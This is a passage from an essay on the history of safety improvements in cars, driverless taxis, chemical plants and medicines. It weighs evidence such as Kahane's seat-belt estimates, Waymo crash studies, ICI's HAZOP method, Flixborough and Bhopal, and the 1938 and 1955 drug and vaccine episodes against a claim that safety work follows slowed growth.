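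In 1959 Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other manufacturers use the patent. Bohlin later analysed 28,000 Swedish accidents and found that unbelted people died at speeds across the whole range, while no one wearing the belt died below 60 mph. American makers were slower, and Kahane dates the general move to three-point belts in American cars to the mid-1970s.

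Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that manufacturers already knew how to protect people in the "second collision", when the occupants hit the inside of the car, but had chosen to spend their money on styling. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee. Yearly road deaths had risen 40% in five years. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and the first standards took effect on 1 January 1968.

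Many of the standards made existing practice compulsory. Manufacturers had already improved door locks in the early 1960s, and some 1967 cars had energy-absorbing steering columns. According to Kahane, most new light trucks had front lap belts by 1964, and a rule required them in 1971. Most had electronic stability control by 2008, and the rule requiring it took effect in stages from 2009. The rules could still have had an effect, since manufacturers often knew that one was coming, and a rule also reaches the buyers and makers who would have held out. Kahane credits about 11% of the lives saved to improvements that came before the standards or went beyond them.

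The standards were slow to affect the death rate because old cars stayed on the road and most people did not wear the belts in the new ones. For 1974 models, regulators tried to force belt use with an interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. Belt use then declined until the early 1980s, when observers in 19 cities saw only about one driver in seven wearing a belt.

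In 1984 the Transportation Department announced that it would require automatic protection, such as airbags, unless states with two thirds of the population passed belt laws. To avoid the requirement, carmakers lobbied for the laws, and New York passed the first one that year. Kahane estimates that seat belts saved 1,151 lives in 1984 and 5,971 in 1988. He identifies this as the only abrupt improvement in the vehicle index since 1960. Cars had had belts for years, and the new laws required drivers to wear them, so we can explain the improvement without a new invention or a plateau in performance. According to IIHS, 91.2% of people in front seats wore belts by 2024.

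### Risk compensation

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that if a seat belt or a padded dashboard makes a crash less deadly, hurrying becomes less dangerous for the driver, and some drivers will hurry more. Taking more risk because a safety measure offers protection is called risk compensation.

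Peltzman fitted an equation to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, drinking and the number of young drivers, and projected it over 1966–72. Actual deaths in those years were about as high as the equation predicted without regulation, whereas engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new safety devices. His yearly data also suggested that the standards had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

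Leon Robertson, a researcher at IIHS, replied in 1977 that Peltzman's totals mixed cars that had to meet the standards with trucks and motorcycles that did not, at a time when motorcycling was growing fast. In 1981 he compared cars built before and after the standards and found fewer deaths among occupants of the newer ones, with no matching rise in pedestrian deaths. He estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives in 1975–78. John Graham and Steven Garber reanalyzed Peltzman's data in 1984 and found that his result depended heavily on the mathematical form of his equation. A different and equally plausible form implied that the standards had saved a substantial number of lives.

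Kahane's later figures suggest that both sides were some way off. He estimates that vehicle technology prevented about 5% of potential occupant deaths in 1972, the last year of Peltzman's data. An effect that small would be very hard to find in seven years of national totals. Peltzman may well have been right to doubt the 20%, but the effect was probably small mainly because most people were still in older cars or not wearing their belts. For 1975–78, Kahane estimates that the technology saved about 14,000 lives, well under half of Robertson's estimate. The cars in Robertson's study that met the standards were also newer than the others, and newer cars tend to have fewer fatal crashes for other reasons.

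Kahane's method can't show how much drivers compensate, though. It estimates the effect of a device for the same driver on the same road, so any extra crashes due to bolder driving end up in the "everything else" index. He estimates that without the safety technologies, there would have been 2.19 occupant deaths per 100 million miles in 1983 and 2.20 in 2007. The share of deaths involving drunk drivers fell considerably over roughly the same period, so something must have offset the benefit. Kahane points to more elderly drivers, a period of smaller cars followed by one of SUVs that rolled over easily, and more driving for leisure. Riskier driving in safer cars would have had the same effect. Even so, the actual rate fell from 1.92 to 1.08, so compensation can't have cancelled most of the gain.

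Pedestrians offer a better test, because a driver's seat belt doesn't protect them. If belt laws had made people drive much more dangerously, pedestrian deaths should have jumped in the mid-1980s. IIHS counts 7,025 pedestrian deaths in 1984 and 6,870 in 1988, and deaths per mile driven fell by 17%. People may have been walking less, which would hide part of any increase in danger. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav accounted for such trends by comparing states that passed belt laws at different times. They found that the laws saved lives, though fewer than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people.

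Risk compensation seems to be real for devices that drivers can feel working. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cabs with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as cabs without them, and their drivers braked harder and took corners more sharply. Antilock brakes on cars are also missing from Kahane's list of technologies that save lives. But a steering column that collapses in a crash doesn't change how the car feels to drive, so most drivers probably couldn't respond to it.

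### Driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its driverless mileage is growing quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports 271 million by September.

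*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises peer-reviewed studies in which Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers. The first study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. The second, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

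Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average human driver's car, but this explains very little of the difference in their insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that in an insurance study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with humans in recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

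Waymo took part in all of those studies, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from IIHS. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers report far fewer, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Counting only the crashes that met that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

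The advantage varies between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. The results also cover only one company. California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and Cruise later gave up its taxi business.

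These studies count crashes, injuries and claims, and the mileage is still too small to conclude much about deaths. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles. Comparisons with human drivers also don't show whether Waymo's own crash rate is falling as it expands. But Waymo reached a much lower crash rate than human drivers while its service was still small and growing fast, the reverse of the order the strong form predicts.

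## Chemical plants

Boilers and cars killed people often enough for researchers to track the death rate from year to year. Disasters at chemical plants are rare and vary enormously in size, so researchers can date the growth of the plants and the invention of safety methods much more easily than they can date the fall in harm.

Ethylene is a good measure of growth because it goes into about a third of all chemical products, including the plastic polyethylene. Firms make it in plants called crackers, which heat oil or gas with steam until large molecules break into smaller ones. *The Scale of Ethylene Plants* (Cantley, 1979) draws on a 1974 account in which early crackers made about 30,000 tonnes a year. Plants could make about 100,000 tonnes a year by the early 1960s, and the largest could make 500,000 by 1974, a rise of roughly 14% a year between those dates.

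Firms built larger plants because they cost less per tonne of capacity. A plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6, by an engineers' rule of thumb, so a plant five times as large costs 2.6 times as much. In 1974 engineers expected plants to stop growing at about 500,000 tonnes, partly because the largest equipment was becoming too big to make in a workshop.

They were wrong about the limit, since ethylene plants kept growing. *Large ethylene plants present unique design, construction challenges*, in Oil & Gas Journal, puts a typical cracker in 2000 at 1 to 1.4 million tonnes. *Building Tomorrow's Mega-Scale Ethylene Plants* (Kromp, Kracker and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 2017 the industry had six years' experience with plants of 1.5 million tonnes. But plant size grew only about 3% or 4% a year between 1974 and 2000. This figure somewhat exaggerates the slowdown because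 it compares the largest plants of 1974 with typical plants of other years. Ammonia plants also kept growing, but more slowly, from a few hundred tonnes a day around 1960 to about 1,000 by the late 1960s and 3,300 in 2006.

Counts of innovations also fell after 1973. For *Innovation and Productivity in U.S. Industry*, Baily and Chakrabarti (1985) had engineering students search trade journals for innovations in the American chemical industry, leaving out medicines. Chemical engineers then ranked the innovations by technical importance.

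| Innovations per year | 1967–73 | 1974–79 | 1980–82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products | 332.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| New processes | 39.0 | 32.3 | 34.7 |
| Radical or major new processes | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| New processes that cut pollution | 8.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

New products almost stopped appearing, while the number of new processes fell by only a sixth. The industry's productivity growth, adjusted for idle plant, dropped from 3.1% a year in 1965–73 to 1.9% in 1973–79 and then partly recovered. Total capacity kept growing for much longer. Oil & Gas Journal's *Record capacity increase occurs amidst growing ethylene demand* (2001) reports that firms added more ethylene capacity in 2000 than in any earlier year. So growth in plant size and the introduction of new products slowed around 1973 but did not stop.

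The last row of the table is a small test of the strong form of the claim. The share of new processes aimed at reducing pollution stayed between 22% and 23% in all three periods. It should have risen after 1973 if firms turned to reducing pollution only once other improvements became harder to find. Pollution control differs from accident prevention, but firms often have to change the same equipment for both.

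### Why size makes rare accidents worse

A bigger plant usually holds more material. In the 1960s firms also raised temperatures and pressures, and increasingly built one large line of equipment instead of several small ones. When a pipe breaks, much of the hot liquid inside flashes into vapour, as water does when a boiler bursts. Unlike steam, which does its damage near the boiler, a cloud of fuel or poison can drift a long way before it ignites or poisons people.

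If every plant were equally likely to explode, replacing small plants with large ones could reduce the average damage per tonne of product, while making the worst accident much worse. The distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so eight times as much fuel doubles the distance and quadruples the area. Eight small plants exploding separately would therefore damage twice as much ground as one plant holding the same total fuel.

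Small leaks often disperse or burn without exploding. Large clouds are more likely to explode, and they can also reach the control room, the plant next door or a town. As a result, a few accidents account for most of the harm. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) gives an example from 43 American refineries that use hydrofluoric acid, a very poisonous chemical, to make petrol. Six of the refineries accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs in 2014–23.

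Engineers also knew little about what some of these chemicals would do in a large spill. Refineries had used hydrofluoric acid since the 1940s, but the physicist Ronald Koopman ran large spill tests only in the 1980s. His team released 1,000 gallons and expected most of it to form a pool. Instead it formed a mist that stayed close to the ground and could travel miles downwind, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*.

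### How ICI learned to look for hazards

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) was Britain's largest chemical company. Trevor Kletz, a chemist who ran several of its plants, became a part-time safety officer in 1955 and found the work dull. In *Trevor Kletz*, he told Flavell-While that safety then meant removing obvious mechanical hazards and ordering protective clothing, and nobody thought it needed technical knowledge.

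Ken Gee, a production manager, introduced the method that changed this. ICI already used a technique called critical examination to question management decisions, and Gee applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. His team spent three days a week for four months going through every part of the design, and found many hazards and operating problems they would otherwise have missed. Kletz considered this the first recognisable hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, and histories usually date it to 1963 or 1964. In the same period, American missile engineers were developing their own forms of hazard analysis, a methodical search for dangers before an accident.

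A HAZOP team usually includes a designer, someone who will run the plant and a leader who keeps the discussion in order. They choose one section of the drawing, such as a single pipe, and agree on what it should do. Suppose a pump sends liquid from a storage tank through the pipe to a reactor, where it reacts with a second chemical and gives off heat. The reactor is at higher pressure than the tank. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure to describe possible deviations, then asks how each could happen and what it would do.

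| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump stops | The second chemical builds up in the reactor, then reacts all at once when flow returns | Shut off the second chemical automatically when flow stops |
| More flow | A control valve sticks open | The reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it | Add a separate shut-off valve that closes at high temperature |
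| Reverse flow | The pump stops and the reactor pushes its contents back | The chemicals react in the storage tank, which has no cooling | Fit a non-return valve and an automatic shut-off valve |
| More pressure | Operators close the valves at both ends and the sun warms the trapped liquid | The liquid expands and bursts the pipe | Fit a small relief valve |

For each deviation, the team decides whether the existing protection is good enough. If it isn't, they agree on a change or assign someone to find one. They mark the pipe as finished and move to the next. Other guide words include "less" and "as well as", which prompts the team to ask what would happen if water or rust got into the pipe.

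The method is limited by the team's knowledge, and it mostly considers one deviation at a time, while accidents often combine several. *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) notes that safety analysts had not identified the combination of conditions that led to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

HAZOP could also make plants work better. IChemE's *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996* includes the recollections of Volker Maier, a chemist on the first Australian project to use it. He recalled that an earlier plant had needed more than three months and many changes to start up properly, while the part designed with a HAZOP never needed significant changes. This is one man's memory of one project, and the team had also tried the process in a pilot plant, which may also have helped.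 But it suggests why a production manager, rather than a safety officer, invented the method.

So ICI developed HAZOP about ten years before the slowdown, while plants were growing at their fastest. Growth helped create the need for it, because a new generation of larger, hotter plants was having fires and explosions. Kletz says in *Safety Newsletter Introduction* that ICI's fatal accident rate worsened for ten years before 1968. Five people died in three years at one works. Gee, by then a director, persuaded the board that it needed a safety adviser with a technical background, and Kletz took the job in 1968.

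Kletz promoted HAZOP and held weekly discussions of past accidents. He also started a newsletter, which went to about 30 colleagues at first and to several thousand readers by 1982, many of them outside ICI. ICI let him publicise its mistakes partly because other firms sent their own accident reports in return. ICI also had a commercial reason, since competitors who learned what it did about safety might spend as much on safety themselves.

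### ICI's death rate

According to Flavell-While, ICI's fatal accident rate fell from 7 deaths per 100 million working hours in 1968 to 2.5 in 1982, a drop of 64%, or about 7% a year. A hundred million hours is about the working lives of 1,000 people. Process risks such as fires, explosions and toxic leaks caused four of the 7 deaths in the 1968 rate and almost none in the 1982 rate.

Nearly all the improvement was in process deaths. Other deaths, from causes such as falls and vehicles, went from about 3 to about 2.5. If better hospitals or a general improvement in British factories had caused most of the decline, these other deaths should have dropped much more. The figures therefore support Kletz's view that technical safety work caused it.

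They don't prove it, because ICI appointed him after a bad run, and accident rates often fall after a bad run even if nobody does anything. Swuste and colleagues describe this as a common flaw in safety studies from the period. But ten years of worsening is rather long for bad luck, and the new plants were an obvious cause.

ICI's death rate fell from a peak that growth had helped create, and the fall spans the slowdown of 1973. The figures for 1968 and 1982 can't show how much of the fall came before 1973, and the original graph used five-year averages, which would blur the timing anyway. The strong form of the claim could be right about the death rate even though it is wrong about when ICI invented its method.

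### Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed a plant at Flixborough in the north of England and killed 28 people. The owner, Nypro, made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, and had recently expanded the plant's capacity from 20,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. In the new section, hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through six large reactors in a row.

In March the staff had found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe to keep production going. The openings on the reactors were 28 inches across, but the widest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the fitters built the pipe with two bends. Their only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. They attached each end of the pipe to a flexible metal bellows and rested the pipe on scaffolding.

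Pressure inside a bent pipe between two bellows tends to twist it and force the bellows out of line. A qualified mechanical engineer would probably have calculated this, but the works engineer had left and Nypro had not replaced him. The staff tested the pipe for leaks, but not at the pressure that would open the plant's safety valves. The pipe held for two months and then gave way, releasing tens of tonnes of cyclohexane, which exploded within about a minute. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room. Many more people would have been in the offices if it had not been a Saturday. The official inquiry blamed the temporary pipe, though some engineers argued that a smaller pipe had failed first.

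A HAZOP of the original design could not have caught this, because Nypro changed the plant afterwards. Even a study of the temporary pipe might have missed the fault, since a HAZOP team largely assumes each part is strong enough for its job. Companies also needed a rule against altering a plant before a competent engineer had checked the change. ICI's H. G. Lawley published a detailed account of HAZOP in April 1974, two months before the explosion, so few firms outside ICI can have been using it by then.

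Only about 6% of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the plant, so Nypro had to keep a huge amount circulating. Kletz also argued that a more efficient process would have needed less, and a leak would then have done less damage. He published this idea in 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", and it became known as inherently safer design. Designers can keep less of a dangerous material, replace it with a less dangerous one, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, or arrange the plant so that a failure does less harm. These changes work even when operators are careless or protective equipment is broken.

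Unlike HAZOP, this idea came after the slowdown. But it came from an accident at a plant that had recently more than tripled its capacity, and Kletz did not need growth to stop to think of it. Most designers had been confident they could control large amounts of dangerous material, so they had given little thought to keeping less of it.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticides at Bhopal using methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that it stored in large amounts. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes. The reaction heated the liquid until most of it escaped as gas over the sleeping city. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while many investigators think the water came from workers washing out pipes nearby.

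Several safeguards should have limited the disaster. A refrigeration unit could have slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier, partly to save money. A scrubber, which neutralises gas with caustic soda, was on standby and too small for such a large release. Workers had disconnected the flare tower, which could have burned some of the gas, because a corroded section of pipe needed replacing. Firefighters' water jets could not reach the top of the vent.

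The first official count was 2,259 deaths. The state government later confirmed 3,787, and some estimates that include later deaths exceed 15,000. Even the lowest figure is about 80 times the number killed at Flixborough.

The Bhopal disaster came eleven years after the industry's slowdown began, and growth was not the immediate problem. Pesticide sales had disappointed the company, the plant was running well below capacity, and managers were cutting staff and maintenance. A technology that stops growing can become more dangerous if its owners lose money and cut maintenance, a possibility that the usual account of safety omits.

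Inherently safer design would have helped here, because the plant did not need to store so much of the poison. Kletz had published the idea six years before the disaster, but he doubted that the people responsible at Union Carbide had ever heard of it. After the disaster, Union Carbide and other companies greatly reduced their stocks.

### How the methods spread

Other companies and governments took much longer than ICI to adopt hazard analysis. The British chemical industry's association published a guide to HAZOP in 1977. In 1976 a reactor near Seveso in Italy released dioxin over nearby towns, causing a severe skin disease in about 200 people, most of them children. The European Community responded to this accident and Flixborough with the first Seveso Directive in 1982. It required firms holding large amounts of dangerous substances to identify their major hazards, report them to the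 authorities and plan for emergencies. A second directive in 1996 required formal safety management and limited building near such sites, and a third followed in 2012.

In the United States, chemical engineers set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985, a few months after Bhopal. Congress ordered a process safety rule in 1990, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued it in 1992. The rule required firms to analyze hazards, using HAZOP or another accepted method, and to review changes to a plant before making them. In 1996 the EPA issued a rule to protect the public. It requires companies to work out their worst possible release, report past accidents and send the agency a risk management plan. For the most hazardous processes, its prevention requirements are almost identical to OSHA's.

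HAZOP therefore took nearly 30 years to go from Gee's phenol plant to an American regulation. *Risk and management, safety by organisation*, a chapter in a history of safety science, describes the same sequence more generally, in which new techniques appeared in the 1960s and became prominent in the 1970s amid frequent major accidents.

General adoption came after the slowdown, as the strong form implies, but disasters explain the dates better. In Britain the slowdown and Flixborough came within a year or so of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. In the United States the slowdown came eleven years before Bhopal, and firms set up their centre only after the disaster. If slower growth were enough to make firms adopt these methods, American firms should have set up the centre in the 1970s. Slower growth may still have made adoption easier by giving engineers time to study existing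 plants, though ICI's engineers had found that time during the boom.

### What the accident records can settle

Nobody has a good long-run death rate for major chemical accidents. Swuste and colleagues compiled a list of serious accidents in the oil and process industries, but could not calculate rates or trends because they did not know how many plants were operating or how many accidents had gone unreported. A halfway year, the measure used for boilers and cars, therefore cannot be calculated for chemical plants. Even with perfect records, a single disaster like Bhopal would outweigh decades of deaths from ordinary accidents.

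Ordinary injury rates are a poor measure of process safety. A firm can reduce falls and cuts while its pipes corrode. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and an independent review later found that BP had taken its improving injury rate as evidence that the process was safe. At ICI, by contrast, deaths from process accidents almost disappeared while other deaths changed little.

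The American rules are also hard to evaluate because there is no comparable national record of accidents from before OSHA issued its rule in 1992. Companies first sent the EPA their accident histories in 1999, and those went back only to 1994. In more recent EPA data, the rate of reportable accidents fell by about 41%, from 11.9 per 1,000 registered sites in 2014 (147 accidents, 12,396 sites) to 7.0 in 2023 (81 accidents, 11,510 sites). The accident counts may cover only the sites under the EPA's strictest requirements, as one passage in its analysis suggests. Accidents fell while at least part of the industry was growing quickly, with firms building many new American ethylene plants to use cheap shale gas.

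By contrast, reports to the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. Inside Climate News attributes this finding to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group. Firms have had to file these reports only since 2020, so part of the rise could come from firms learning about the requirement. The EPA's figures also stop in 2023, and the two agencies don't count the same accidents. Neither series can show whether the danger of a disaster is rising or falling.

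Regulators have drawn opposite conclusions from this evidence. New Jersey has long required some firms to consider inherently safer designs. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates were no lower in places with such rules, and it dropped a similar national requirement. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's record was inconclusive, because the relevant industries there had only zero to two accidents a year. In 2024 it required refineries and chemical manufacturers to study safer alternatives, and required some of them to adopt at least one protective measure.

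In February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop these duties for existing plants and to require the study only for new processes. The proposal would also either require outside audits only after two accidents in five years or drop them altogether. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year.

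The agency's main argument is cost. Adopting the safer measures would cost about $169 million a year, while accidents at the affected sites cost an average of $278 million a year in 2014–23. The measures would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves. This objection is reasonable if the next decade resembles the last one. But the calculation counts only accidents that occurred, and safer designs matter most for disasters too rare to appear in a ten-year record.

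The White House has also tried to close the Chemical Safety Board, arguing that it duplicates work by the EPA and OSHA, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. Congress refused and gave the board $14 million, funding that Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* says would last until 30 September 2026. For the following year, the White House again proposed closing the board, while a House bill would give it $8 million, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

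On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board sent a team to investigate, but OPB (2026) reported that under the White House's budget the board might run out of money before the team finished.

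## Medicines

Medicines, like chemical plants, have better records of growth than of harm. Researchers can count new drugs year by year, but nobody measured how dangerous the average medicine was in 1940 or 1970. Safety rules may also have slowed the supply of new drugs, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

### Counting new drugs

In the United States, companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine. FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* has the longest official series of approvals (NDA stands for new drug application). The table averages that series' yearly counts of new molecular entities, which are active ingredients that no company has marketed before. Figures for 2023–25 come from FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

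| Period | New drugs approved per year |
|---|---|
| 1951–61 | 19.3 |
| 1963–73 | 12.9 |
| 1974–80 | 18.7 |
| 1981–90 | 22.8 |
| 1991–2000 | 31.5 |
| 2001–10 | 22.9 |
| 2011–20 | 41.2 |
| 2021–25 | 47.4 |

New drug approvals peaked at 26 in 1959, fell to an average of 13 after 1962 and had returned to about their old level by the mid-1970s. They jumped to 53 in 1996, a few years after Congress let FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and then fell again. Since about 2010 they have roughly doubled. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025. An unofficial tally, Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), had reached 57 by the end of November, two short of the 2018 record of 59.

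The counts since 2004 include some biological products, such as antibodies, that another part of FDA used to handle. Without the 12 biologics, the 2025 count is still 34 new drugs, well above the average for the 1950s. Newer drugs also tend to have fewer potential patients. Half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases, which FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans.

The figures before 1951 are much less reliable. FDA took them from a private compiler, Paul de Haen, whose count was 38 new drugs in 1949 and 32 in 1950. FDA's own count for 1951 is 10, and the change of source probably explains most of that drop. Another count, described by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, has fewer than four new drugs a year before 1950. So it would be unwise to date the industry's peak to 1949.

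The pace of drug invention levelled off, with yearly approvals barely higher in the 2000s than in the 1950s. What medicine could do for patients kept growing, because even a steady 20 new drugs a year adds 20 treatments to the ones doctors already have.

### Output per dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry R&D spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, the rule of thumb for the rapid improvement of computer chips.

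The fall happened because spending per drug grew, while the number of approvals did not decline over the long run. Over the same period, many research tools became far cheaper, including DNA sequencing and automated chemical screening. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* gives one explanation, which is that good drugs become cheap competitors when their patents expire. A new blood pressure drug has to beat several old ones that cost very little. Generic drugs rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% now. Companies have therefore moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has had less success.

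Researchers test candidate drugs on cells or animals before giving them to patients. A test is useful if it ranks the candidates roughly by how well they would work in people. Animal tests for bacterial infections did this well, so researchers found good antibiotics and eventually had little commercial reason to keep using the tests. The diseases that still lack good treatments are often the ones with poor tests, and screening a hundred times as many chemicals doesn't help much if the test picks the wrong ones.

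The decline stopped around 2010 and a modest recovery began. Scannell attributes this partly to genetics, which has made it easier to find the cause of some rare diseases and the patients who have them. Costs have continued to rise, though. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and finds no sustained turnaround. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which covers large companies, reports that the cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. American consumer prices rose by nearly half over those years, so if Deloitte's figures aren't adjusted for inflation, the real cost in 2025 was about 1.5 times what it was in 2010. Under Eroom's law, it would have been about 3.2 times.

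Returns on that spending have improved too, mostly because of new obesity and diabetes drugs. Deloitte estimates the industry's expected return on late-stage research at 10.1% in 2010, 1.2% in 2022 and 7.0% in 2025. Without those drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025 but reports that clinical trials took longer, reversing earlier gains.

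The choice of measure matters even more for medicines than for cars. Yearly approvals dipped in the 1960s and are now at their highest level. Output per dollar was already falling in the 1950s, during what Scannell describes as a golden age of drug invention (about 1940 to 1970), so it never had a period of fast growth that could level off.

### The elixir and the 1938 Act

American safety law for medicines is older than that golden age. In 1901 thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after receiving diphtheria antitoxin made from the blood of an infected horse. The next year, as FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) recounts, Congress gave the government power to license and inspect makers of vaccines and antitoxins. The 1906 Food and Drugs Act covered other medicines, but it dealt with contamination and false labels, so a company could legally sell a poisonous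 drug if it was labelled correctly.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) points out that a few simple animal tests or a look at the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

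The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining elixir, and they got back all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA had legal authority to seize it only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have charged the company.

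A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years. Congress passed it after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did nothing for about two months, the company could start selling the drug.

The 1938 Act is strong evidence against the idea that safety rules come only after growth slows. Drug companies had to show evidence of safety before antibiotics, modern blood pressure drugs and antidepressants existed. But the same history supports the weak form of the claim, since companies had been selling untested medicines for generations and Congress acted only after a disaster.

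### The Cutter accident

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that manufacturers had killed with formaldehyde. About 1.8 million American children took part in the 1954 field trial, most of them as unvaccinated controls. The vaccine worked, and the government licensed it on 12 April 1955. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, it did so within a day and under political pressure. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had warned that Salk's procedure did not reliably kill the virus, but Salk did not change it.

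Within two weeks, doctors were reporting polio in children who had just received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company. Some of its batches contained live virus. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the accident, lists several causes. Cutter did not fully understand the process of killing the virus with formaldehyde, one of the three virus strains was unusually dangerous, and the safety tests could easily miss small amounts of live virus. Cutter had also switched to glass filters, which seemed a trivial change. The new filters let through more cell debris, and clumps of it protected the virus inside them from the formaldehyde.

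Published figures for the harm differ because they measure different things. FDA says that more than 260 people contracted polio, including people who caught it from vaccinated children. DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, lists about 164 people paralysed and 10 dead. *The Cutter Incident*, an account on a University of Southern California site, gives 40,000 cases of polio but only 200 people paralysed, so nearly all of those cases must have been mild.

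On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination until inspectors had checked every factory. Vaccination resumed within weeks under stricter rules, with better filtering and more sensitive tests for live virus. The government also turned its small vaccine control laboratory into a full division of the National Institutes of Health that year. These changes came during a boom in vaccine research, and a second polio vaccine, Albert Sabin's, was on the American market by 1962.

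### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a student in 1937, she had helped investigate Elixir Sulfanilamide.

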